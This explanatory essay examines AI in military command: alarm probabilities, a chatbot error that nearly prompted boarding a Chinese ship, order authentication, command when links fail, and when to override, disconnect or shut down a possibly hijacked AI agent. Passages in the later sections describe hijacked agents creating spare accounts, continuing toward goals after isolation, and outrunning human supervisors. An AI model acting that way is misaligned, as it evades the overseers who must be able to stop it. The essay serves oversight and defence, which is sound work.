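Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ships has an intruder, and that a detector catches 95% of intruders but also gives a false alarm on 2% of clean ships. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the ship is compromised is about 4.5%, though many people would guess that it is very high because of the 95% detection rate. Out of 100,000 ships, 100 have an intruder, and the alarm sounds on 95 of those. It also sounds on 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ships, so only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real.

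Suppose each ship also has a second detector, which works independently and has the same error rates. Among the ships where the first alarm sounded, the second also sounds on 95% of the 95 compromised ships, or about 90, and on 2% of the 1,998 clean ones, or about 40. A captain who hears both alarms therefore faces a 69% chance that the ship is compromised.

| What the captain has | Compromised ships | Clean ships | Chance of compromise |
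|---|---|---|---|
| No information yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two independent alarms | about 90 | about 40 | 69% |
| One alarm and a copy of it | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The same calculation works with odds, which start at 1 to 999 for an intruder. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely on a compromised ship as on a clean one (95% divided by 2%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5. A third such alarm would raise the chance of an intruder to about 99%.

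A second warning that only copies the first multiplies the odds of an intruder by one, so it adds no evidence. Suppose it comes from a screen in another compartment that displays the first detector's output. That screen will turn red whenever the detector sounds, whether the alarm is true or false. All 1,998 clean ships with a false alarm will have a second warning too, and the chance of an intruder stays at 4.5%, however many screens are added. Likewise, if someone has corrupted a database, five staff sections that consult it will give the same false report, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first reading.

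A second warning is often neither a copy of the first nor fully independent of it. Two detectors from different makers may use the same network data and be fooled by the same odd event. If the second detector also sounds on half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of an intruder when both sound is only about 8%. An officer therefore needs to know where each warning gets its data before counting warnings. A lookout with binoculars detects less than radar but is a useful check on it, because an intruder in the radar cannot change what the lookout sees.

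The probability of an intrusion before any alarm sounds matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If an intruder has just disabled two sister ships, that probability might be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would raise it to 84%. A crew that hasn't heard about the other ships would treat the same alarm as a nuisance, so headquarters can improve a crew's judgement by telling it quickly about attacks elsewhere.

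This arithmetic also shows why the operators in the GAO review were right to draw no conclusion from a warning that was always red. Such a warning is as likely on a clean system as on a compromised one. Crashes are almost as uninformative on a system that often crashes. A day without alarms from a working detector would lower the chance of an intruder from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But if an intruder could always switch the detector off, the chance would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

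A 4.5% chance is far too low to justify firing at anyone. But it is 45 times the chance before the alarm, and easily enough to justify checking the ship's position by another method or asking a nearby ship what its radar shows. These checks take minutes, and an independent result would greatly raise or lower the odds. Real officers do not have such precise numbers, because nobody knows the chance that an AI has compromised a particular destroyer, and an attacker who studies a detector can make its published error rates useless.

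### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report, which had circulated across the US military, described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

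According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's account, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot. The analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest that came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.

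The analyst did not catch the mistake and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then sent out the report. The evidence was no stronger, but it now looked like the documents commanders usually rely on. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship.

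Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

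One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is an untestable judgement about how China would have reacted. The rest of the story depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations headquarters did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the chatbot might or might not have been the GenAI.mil platform.

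Public accounts also leave out what prompted the late check. A rule may have required someone to go back to the evidence before a boarding, or one officer may have felt uneasy. The difference is important because a rule would probably catch the next error of this kind, while unease might not. There is some reason to doubt that a rule existed, since officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent safety standards.

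The analyst's conduct fits the pattern of automation bias, though the analyst's own account is not public. Veteran intelligence officials gave CNN two other explanations that may apply more widely: AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and younger analysts who grew up with these tools may check the output less. One source said the intelligence agencies had seen similar errors before. No public count of these errors exists, and any count would leave out those that nobody caught.

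No hostile AI was involved in the episode. The chatbot made an ordinary error known as a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. But an enemy could have used the same path from the analyst's question to the aircraft. An intruder who wanted American forces to confront a Chinese ship would only have needed to alter one answer about its cargo, without tampering with a weapon, radar or radio. The people who formatted, circulated and acted on that answer would all have been loyal and mostly competent.

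The report's wide circulation may have made things worse. An officer who heard about the nuclear cargo from two other headquarters could easily have taken this as confirmation, although both had read the same document. The useful check was to have someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer interpret the manifest and the intercepts, which could have been done before the first aircraft took off.

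### Checking that an order is genuine

Armed forces have dealt with false orders for much longer than with false chatbot answers. They use authentication, which means checking that a message comes from the person or headquarters named as its sender and that nobody has changed it on the way.

The oldest methods rely on a shared secret. Two radio operators hold the same printed table of letters, which their force replaces at regular intervals. An operator who receives an order by voice reads out a pair of letters from the table, and the caller must find the matching reply. An enemy who can imitate a colonel's voice perfectly but does not have the table will give the wrong reply or none.

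Digital systems do the same job with mathematics. The sender's equipment combines the text of the order with a secret key, which is a long number, to produce a short code that travels with the message. The receiver's equipment checks the code against the text. If anyone has changed even one digit of a map reference, the check fails. The message also needs a time or a serial number, because otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to advance and send it again a week later.

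People also authenticate each other informally, by recognising a voice or familiar phrasing. AI has made this much less safe. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his troops to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own. In July 2025 the State Department warned in a cable that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

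A code check would have exposed both forgeries. The danger is greatest when the secure system is down and officers fall back on ordinary telephones and messaging apps, where a familiar voice may be their only evidence of who is speaking. An attacker could cause the breakdown and then make the call. Written style is also a weaker clue now that staff officers draft routine papers with chatbots, since a real order and a forged one may read much the same.

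An officer who doubts that a call is genuine can hang up and ring back on a number already on file, or send a runner or liaison officer if the distance allows. Officers can also weigh the harm a mistake would do. Obeying a forged order to fire could kill people who pose no threat, while a short delay to confirm a real one often does less harm. It is usually safer to obey an order to hold fire while checking it, but a forged one could leave a ship defenceless as missiles approach.

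A forged order can do harm even when nobody believes it. Officers who have received one may question the next real order, and that delay may be all the attacker wants. Authentication codes reduce this problem because they give officers reason to trust genuine messages as well as to reject false ones.

But a valid code proves only that the message came from equipment holding the right key. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon system did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password and use them. In another, the testers controlled the operators' terminals. An intruder with that kind of access to a headquarters might be able to send an order that passes every check. Keeping the key on a separate device and requiring a second person to approve the message on another machine would make this harder.

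A valid code also does not prove that the sender had the authority to give the order, which even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs lacks. Nor does it prove that the message is true. The report about the Chinese ship was technically authentic because it came from a real analyst at a real command, so even a perfect authentication system would have accepted it.

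## Who is in command when systems or headquarters fail

A captain who has confirmed that a message is genuine still needs to know whether the sender may give the order. American law and Navy regulations are clear about who takes command when a commander dies. They are much less helpful when a commander is alive but out of reach, or when the ship's own software keeps displaying instructions.

### The chain of command in law

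Section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the chain of command from the president to the defense secretary to the combatant commanders. Under section 163, the secretary may ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to oversee the combatant commands, but this role carries no command authority. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force are also outside the operational chain, so the Navy's top admiral cannot order a destroyer in the Gulf to open fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the services train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them.

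US Cyber Command is also a combatant command, with the same rank as Central Command and under the same secretary. It can direct every part of the department to protect the shared military network, but it cannot tell the destroyer where to sail. The captain may therefore get binding instructions about the ship's computers from Cyber Command and about the ship itself from Central Command. If Cyber Command wanted to close a connection that Central Command needed for aiming missiles, the secretary would be the lowest official with authority over both.

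The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may not change much in a battle. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, its approved mission centres on building and sustaining unmanned forces, so Central Command would probably still direct drones in the Gulf. If Congress does not authorise the command, there is a precedent for creating it without a new law. President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018 in a memorandum that cited existing law. Wider powers over equipment and careers would probably need a statute.

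### Losing a commander and losing contact with one

The Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990) set out who takes over when a ship's captain dies or is incapacitated, relieved or absent. The executive officer, who is second in command, is first in line, followed by the most senior of the ship's other officers on board who is eligible to command at sea. Officers designated for engineering or special duty may succeed to command only on shore, so the person who best understands a hacked network may be ineligible to take over the ship.

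If an admiral is incapacitated in battle, the next eligible officer on the flagship takes charge until the proper successor announces that they have taken command. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority of an officer who succeeds to command*, an officer who succeeds after a death or incapacity has all the predecessor's authority, but one who covers a temporary absence may not change the existing organisation.

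In the Navy, losing contact with an admiral does not trigger succession. An admiral whose communications fail is neither incapacitated nor absent from headquarters, so nobody inherits the command. The captains below keep only the authority they already had. If several ships lose contact together, the senior officer present may take charge in an emergency but still cannot grant permissions that only the admiral can give.

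Silence from a headquarters does not by itself transfer command. If it did, an attacker could remove an admiral from command by cutting a cable, and two officers would be giving orders when the link came back. But a captain at sea often cannot tell whether a headquarters has lost its communications or has been destroyed. If it has been destroyed, someone has succeeded the admiral, and the captain does not know who.

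Similar rules apply in Washington, where the deputy secretary of defense acts for a secretary who dies, resigns or cannot do the job. Continuity plans are meant to make such rules work in a disaster. Federal agencies list successors, delegate powers in advance, prepare alternative sites, and arrange for staff elsewhere to take over if a headquarters stops working.

A transfer of authority can go badly even when communications are working and nobody is attacking. On 1 January 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin went into hospital, and the next day some of his powers passed to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks. The legal transfer worked, but Hicks and the White House, who most needed to know the reason for it, did not learn until 4 January that he was in hospital.

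NATO members keep "full command" of their forces and give alliance commanders narrower powers for an operation, so a British frigate that loses contact with a NATO headquarters can still contact its national chain of command. In Britain, the chief of the defence staff commands under the prime minister and defence secretary, and so can originate orders that the American chairman of the Joint Chiefs cannot.

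China's constitution places the armed forces under a Central Military Commission, whose chairman has overall responsibility. In Chinese units, a Communist Party committee makes major decisions collectively, and the commander shares leadership with a political commissar. Party rules allow the unit's leaders to act first in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards. A Chinese captain who lost contact with headquarters might still have to agree with the commissar that the situation counted as an emergency.

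### The destroyer loses its link

Suppose a destroyer escorting a tanker through a strait loses its satellite link to headquarters. Its battle management system, which combines sensor data and recommends movements and targets, keeps displaying instructions. Some came from the admiral before the link failed and others come from the onboard software, but they all appear in the same format.

The captain is in command. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), part of the Navy rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" until a competent authority ends it. Whether the captain may refuse an instruction depends on where it came from.

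| Instruction on the screen | Where it came from | Status | What the captain may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the tanker | The admiral, before the link failed | Binding order | Depart from it only on the captain's own responsibility, and report |
| Leave the tanker and turn north | Software on board | Advice | Reject it |
| Leave the tanker and turn north | Labelled as the admiral's, but nobody can authenticate it | Possibly an order | Look for another way to check, and weigh the harm of each mistake |
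| Fire on a boat that is plainly a harmless fishing vessel | Anyone | Unlawful | Refuse |

The admiral's last genuine order stays in force, and so do the rules of engagement and the law of war. A well-written operation order also includes instructions for lost contact, such as to continue for twelve hours and then sail to a named port. If changed circumstances make the order obsolete, the captain may depart from it but must report immediately to the officer who gave it. If the link is down, the captain can only record the reasons and report as soon as a channel opens. The captain can still defend the ship, since self-defence is one of the captain's duties under the rules of engagement.

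Under Navy rules, a harbour pilot, who comes aboard to guide a ship through local waters, is "merely an adviser", and a captain who runs aground by following a pilot's bad advice remains responsible. The battle management system is in much the same position. One exception for pilots is the Panama Canal, where a separate regulation gives them control of the ship's movements. Putting a warship under the control of software would presumably require an equally explicit rule.

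The captain might also be the one who trusts the machine too much. Suppose the executive officer becomes convinced that an intruder sent the instruction to turn north, but the captain insists on following it. The 1990 regulations allow a subordinate to relieve a captain only in extraordinary circumstances, and with approval from higher authority unless asking for it is clearly impracticable. The executive officer must be certain that the captain is not acting on instructions the executive officer hasn't seen, which is hard to establish when messages have been arriving on the captain's own screen. The decision must also rest on substantial evidence and on the views of others who are qualified to judge, especially on technical matters. Tracing the message may take a technician so long that the ship has already left the tanker alone in the strait.

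### Whether a machine can give an order

The U.S. Army's *AR 600-20, Army Command Policy* reserves command for members of the armed forces who hold a military grade and are eligible to command. Software has no grade, so a soldier who ignores its advice is not disobeying a superior. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, a soldier can be guilty of disobeying a superior officer only if the order came from an officer with the authority to give it.

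A machine can still transmit an order. Under the same manual, an order can take any form and reach the recipient by any means, as long as the recipient can understand it. An admiral's typed message binds the captain even though computers encoded, routed and displayed it.

The case is harder if an admiral announces in advance that ships must go wherever the fleet's scheduling software sends them. A captain who then ignored the software would arguably be disobeying the admiral. Commanders already do something similar when they sign a long flight schedule without reading every line.

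It seems a stretch, though, to say that the admiral ordered a movement they never knew about. A better reading may be that the admiral ordered the ships to obey the software within certain limits, such as a set area and time period. An instruction outside those limits would have no human authority behind it. Neither would one inserted by an intruder, even though it would look the same on the captain's screen. No publicly known court-martial has tested these arguments.

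### The duty to refuse, and who answers for the result

American military law puts most of the risk of disobeying an order on the subordinate, because courts presume that the order is lawful. The presumption does not cover a plainly illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, and obeying such an order is no defence. Lt. William Calley argued that he was following orders when he killed Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, but an appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973 because a person of ordinary sense would have known that such an order was unlawful. British law also punishes disobedience only when the command was lawful.

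This duty protects people far better from atrocities than from orders based on false data. If a compromised system labels a fishing boat as a missile boat, an order to sink it is mistaken but not plainly criminal, and it looks lawful to the sailor at the gun. The sailor can question the label, and should if the boat is in sight and has nets over the side, but a general suspicion of computers is not a legal ground for refusing.

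Afterwards, the captain answers for the order. The law also holds commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known, about their subordinates' crimes and failed to stop them. That rule is hard to apply to software, because a program cannot commit a crime.

It is also unclear how thoroughly a commander must check an AI's recommendation before approving it. Australia's published doctrine sets no standard for a commander who approves an AI-written strike recommendation in under 90 seconds, according to an essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

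An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 shows how many people can share responsibility for an attack. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the strike killed 175 people, mostly young girls. It cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that outdated information had led the Maven targeting system to the school. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blamed the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. On this account, the officer who approved the target was one of several people at fault and may not have been the most careless.

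In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, that would require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Such a law would ensure that someone was answerable, even if that person had no time to check the database.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the unclassified but unpublished document, and NDTV carried their account in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

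These two arrangements differ most when the human does nothing. If a person has to start each action, nothing happens when the operator is distracted, dead or disconnected. If the person only monitors, the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A broken link would therefore halt the first kind of system but leave the second running unsupervised. An attacker who wanted a human-monitored weapon to fire at the wrong target might only need to mislead the software and then keep the supervisor occupied.

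According to the doctrine, faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their areas.

When asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This could be true of today's systems even if the new chapter describes later ones. Doctrine guides planning but does not authorise any weapon. Autonomous weapons need a separate review under Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered the department to update in June.

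One public trace of the revision is in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), which lists new Air Force targeting doctrine, released on 1 May, that incorporates updates from the joint document, including 50 revised definitions. The *Quarterly*'s short summary covers civilian harm and the handling of targets that appear during an operation, but not AI-initiated action, so an officer who relied on it would not learn that the joint doctrine had changed on this point.

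### How the Army widens what its agents may do

Army Cyber Command is dealing with the same issue on its networks, where an action usually means blocking a connection rather than firing a missile. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reported in August 2026 that the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Eubank, said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent could accept risk on its own behalf.

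Each AI agent learns a job that a human also does and must qualify for it before getting a mission (TechRadar, *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*). After people have watched the agent work, a governance board decides whether it may do that task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October, Eubank told a conference that all work still had a human in the loop, while the command considered daily and weekly what the agents might do alone (MeriTalk, 2026).

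Project Griffin, a pilot programme, would go further by letting AI agents respond to intruders within limits people set beforehand. The Army received 108 proposals and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth a combined $2.6 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* and ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

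DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the controls the Army requested. Administrators would set how certain the system must be before it takes each type of action, from temporarily blocking network traffic to repairing a vulnerability. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, an "undo" function would reverse commands, and the system would keep a complete record of what it did.

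These limits apply to defence, but the same command has also sought an offensive agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

### The case for authority at machine speed

In April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to discuss a fictional crisis in the Pacific in 2027. An enemy's AI attacked Army networks repeatedly and adapted to each defence, arguably too fast for people to keep up. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank concluded it was unrealistic to tell defenders to "patch faster". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation. Eubank set his staff to work on a "risk continuum" that could give AI agents more freedom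 in war than in peace.

The exercise was a seminar without a detailed simulation, and many of the advisers worked in an industry that sells these tools. It cannot show that agents would have won, but the argument does not depend on that. If an intruder can copy a file store in a minute and an analyst needs ten minutes to approve a block, waiting for approval lets the intruder take the files. Defenders can also reverse many defensive steps, and wrongly blocking a connection usually does less harm than letting an intruder steal a plan.

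Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems when it takes two seconds. People were involved at every step aboard the USS Vincennes, and the ship still shot down an airliner. A commander who sets an agent's limits in peacetime, with lawyers and engineers in the room, may judge better than a tired officer who clicks "approve" 300 times in a night. An agent that already has permission to act can also keep protecting a ship's network after the ship loses contact with the specialists ashore.

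### The case against it

Attackers have reason to hijack an AI agent that has authority to act. Wayne Sok, who manages cyber-defence products for the Army, warned that vulnerable agents operating across the network would make it less secure. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying in April that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI.

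An attacker could cause an agent to cut off its own side without hijacking it, by making friendly traffic look hostile. An undo function restores the connection, but people would still have missed anything sent while it was down, which might include a warning of incoming missiles.

False alarms could do the same damage even without an enemy. Pugh said that the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%, but that figure does not measure how often it flags innocent traffic. Most alarms could be false, as with a ship's intrusion detector, and an agent would act on them. Confidence thresholds would help only if the system's confidence estimates were reliable, even against an enemy who had studied the system.

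People also supervise agents less closely as the agents get faster. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an officer six months. People who check on such an agent once a day can review only a sample of its work, or its own summary. Commanders distinguish between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That distinction is hard to maintain when nobody has time to examine what the AI has produced.

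The case for speed is convincing for narrow, quickly reversible actions on a force's own network, which is where the Army plans to start. It is much weaker for firing weapons, since nobody can undo a strike, and for anything that touches another country's systems. One problem with the risk continuum is that agents would earn trust in peacetime and then get their widest powers in a war, when the traffic looks different, an enemy is trying to deceive them and their supervisors are exhausted.

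A commander who delegates to an AI agent has to decide beforehand what it may do if it loses contact with its supervisors. A captain who loses contact keeps command, remembers the purpose of the last order and will have to justify departing from it, whereas an agent has only the permissions that were left enabled. The cautious choice is to have the agent's wider powers lapse when contact fails, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link. If the powers continue, the enemy can use the same jamming to cut off the people who might have stopped the agent.

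## Deciding whether to override, disconnect or shut down

A captain who suspects that an intruder has hijacked one of the ship's AI agents can overrule a single action, take away the agent's permissions, cut its network off from the others, or shut the whole system down.

| Step | Who may order it on a destroyer | Time to take effect | What the ship loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one action | The operator or the officer on watch | Seconds, if someone notices in time | That action |
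| Withdraw an agent's permissions | The captain, or an administrator acting for the captain | Seconds to minutes | The agent's work, which people must take over |
| Isolate a network | The captain for the ship's own network, Cyber Command for the shared military network | Minutes to hours | Data and orders from outside |
| Shut the system down | The captain | Minutes, and perhaps hours to restart | Everything the system does, and some evidence of the attack |

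The times are rough estimates and depend on the equipment. Who can order each step follows from the captain's general responsibility for the ship and Cyber Command's power to direct the defence of the shared network. Standing orders could reserve some of these steps for a higher headquarters.

An override works only if a person knows about the action before it happens. An officer can refuse a strike that an agent proposes, but if the agent changes a hundred network settings a minute, the officer will probably learn of the changes afterwards. An override also leaves the intruder in the system, where it can try something else.

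Administrators can stop the agent from acting by withdrawing its permissions, but they have to find every password and account it could use. An agent with broad rights may have created a spare account weeks earlier. Administrators also have to work from a machine that the agent cannot alter.

Cutting the ship's outside connection stops the AI at once if the model runs on a distant server, but a model on the ship's own computers can keep working towards its goal. Some malware also checks regularly that it can reach another computer and wipes data when it cannot, so isolating an infected machine can trigger the wipe.

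A full shutdown stops all software, but it also erases the contents of the computers' working memory, which investigators may need to identify the attacker. If the intruder altered the stored programs, the hostile code will run again when the computers restart.

Restoring permissions can also be dangerous. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, commanders told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the automatic system could not fire. Ten days later, according to former soldier Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and the officer in charge told them to ready the launchers. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

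### What the Pentagon requires when a weapon fails

The Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2023) says the department's January 2023 revision did not radically change the directive, which it considers an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons.

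Under the directive's main instruction on failure, an autonomous weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander sets. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator before continuing.

The 2012 text also covered lost contact, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has chosen. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and its link fails, it must not pick new targets on its own. A fully autonomous weapon can choose targets without a link, so when it loses contact, the main restraints on it are the limits on time and area.

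Those limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. The 2012 directive's list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The directive requires protection against tampering, but it covers the design, testing and approval of weapons and gives no instructions for what a captain should do immediately after that protection fails.

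The directive also leaves out much of the military's AI. It does not apply to tools for cyber operations, so it does not cover the Army's network agents. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes software that only recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Officers would then have stronger grounds for demanding a tested way to stop it.

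President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) pointed to continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished an update privately, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without an announcement.

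### The Senate's fail-safe terms

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more detailed requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Autonomous weapons and military AI would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to follow what the system is doing
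- a way for people to intervene or end an action
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The requirement for manual control means that people must be able to operate a system as well as stop it. A drone that stops responding to its software may still be over a town, and somebody has to fly it home. However, a ship's crew cannot take over a task that none of them is trained to do, or one that is too fast for people, such as tracking 30 incoming drones at once.

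The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders could check it to see whether another unit had seen the same strange behaviour. The Pentagon's test office would have to verify that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, even though the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

Democrats wrote most of this language, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. That gives it a better chance of becoming law than it would have as a separate bill, though the full Senate and the House still have to agree on the same text and the president has to sign it. Defense Daily's December report treated the robot warfare command in the same bill as unsettled, which suggests that Congress had not finished the bill. There is no public sign yet of whether the fail-safe terms will stay in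 the final version.

### When disconnecting is worth the cost

Neither the directive nor the bill says how sure an officer should be before disconnecting a system. A simple rule is to disconnect when the loss this is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of disconnecting. In symbols, disconnect when

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the system is compromised, *L* is the loss if the attack runs its course, *r* is the share of that loss that disconnecting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of doing without the system. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the lowest chance that justifies disconnecting:

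p > C / (r × L)

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to the ship, disconnecting the system would prevent 80% of that harm, and doing without the system would do 20 units of harm. The threshold is 20 divided by 80, or 25%. In the earlier example of a ship's intrusion detector, the chance of compromise was 4.5% after one alarm, well below the threshold, and 69% after two independent alarms, well above it.

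A milder step has a lower threshold. Suppose withdrawing one agent's permissions would cause a loss of 2 units but prevent half the loss from a compromise, or 50 units. It is worth doing whenever the chance of compromise is above 2 divided by 50, or 4%, so a single alarm is just enough to justify it.

This also means the captain should now compare full disconnection with withdrawing permissions instead of with doing nothing. Disconnecting prevents 30 more units of loss if the system is compromised but causes 18 more itself, so it is the better choice only when the chance of compromise is above 60%. Officers with good intermediate options should therefore disconnect less often.

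The agent's speed complicates the calculation. If withdrawing its permissions takes 90 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds takes 45 more actions in that time. Suppose that disconnecting the system also takes 90 seconds, and that the agent needs 200 equally harmful actions to cause the full loss of 100. If the attack starts at the first alarm, the threshold rises the longer the captain waits to order the disconnection.

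| Wait before the order | Actions completed before the agent stops | Loss still preventable | Chance of compromise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 77.5 | 26% |
| 1 minute | 75 | 62.5 | 32% |
| 3 minutes | 135 | 32.5 | 62% |
| 5 minutes | 195 | 2.5 | Not worth it even if certain |

Waiting a minute for an independent second alarm is worthwhile here. The wait raises the threshold from 26% to 32%, but a second alarm would raise the chance of compromise far above either figure. After five minutes, the captain might know for certain that an intruder was responsible, but there would be almost nothing left to save.

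The harm from disconnecting depends heavily on what the ship is doing. In port it might be 5 units, which would lower the original 25% threshold to about 6%. With missiles on the way it might be 90, and then the captain should keep even a system that is certainly compromised, because fighting without it would be worse than leaving the intruder in place. The best target for an attacker is therefore a system the ship cannot spare at that moment.

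An enemy who knew the rule could also abuse it by setting off alarms until the crew disconnected a healthy system. The estimate of the harm from disconnecting should allow for this, but the risk is hard to quantify, and the other inputs are guesses too. Still, before a voyage, a captain can estimate how much harm losing each system would do and decide which alarms should lead to which step. That leaves less to work out during the 90 seconds in which the agent takes its 45 actions.

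### The Pentagon's disconnections in 2008 and 2015

In October 2008 analysts at the National Security Agency found malware known as agent.btz sending signals from inside the military's classified network. The Pentagon later blamed a foreign intelligence agency and said the infection began when someone plugged a USB drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

Shutting down the classified network would have cut off forces fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks, took the narrower step of banning USB drives in November. Even that hampered troops with poor connections, who used the drives to carry images and reports between computers. The command partly lifted the ban in February 2010.

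The National Security Agency found an even narrower remedy. The malware kept requesting instructions, so the agency's specialists worked out how to send it an instruction to shut down. This would be much harder against an AI agent that could plan its next step without outside instructions.

Cleaning the infected machines took about 14 months, partly because the military did not know what machines it had. Gen. Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, recalled asking how many computers were on the network and waiting more than a month for an answer. Without a list of machines, it is hard to carry out an order to isolate every infected one.

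In July 2015 intruders used a deceptive email to get into the unclassified email system of the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Gen. Martin Dempsey, then the chairman, later said that they had taken control within an hour and stolen passwords from him and hundreds of other officers. The Pentagon took the whole system offline for nearly two weeks while technicians replaced hardware and software. About 4,000 people lost their ordinary work email.

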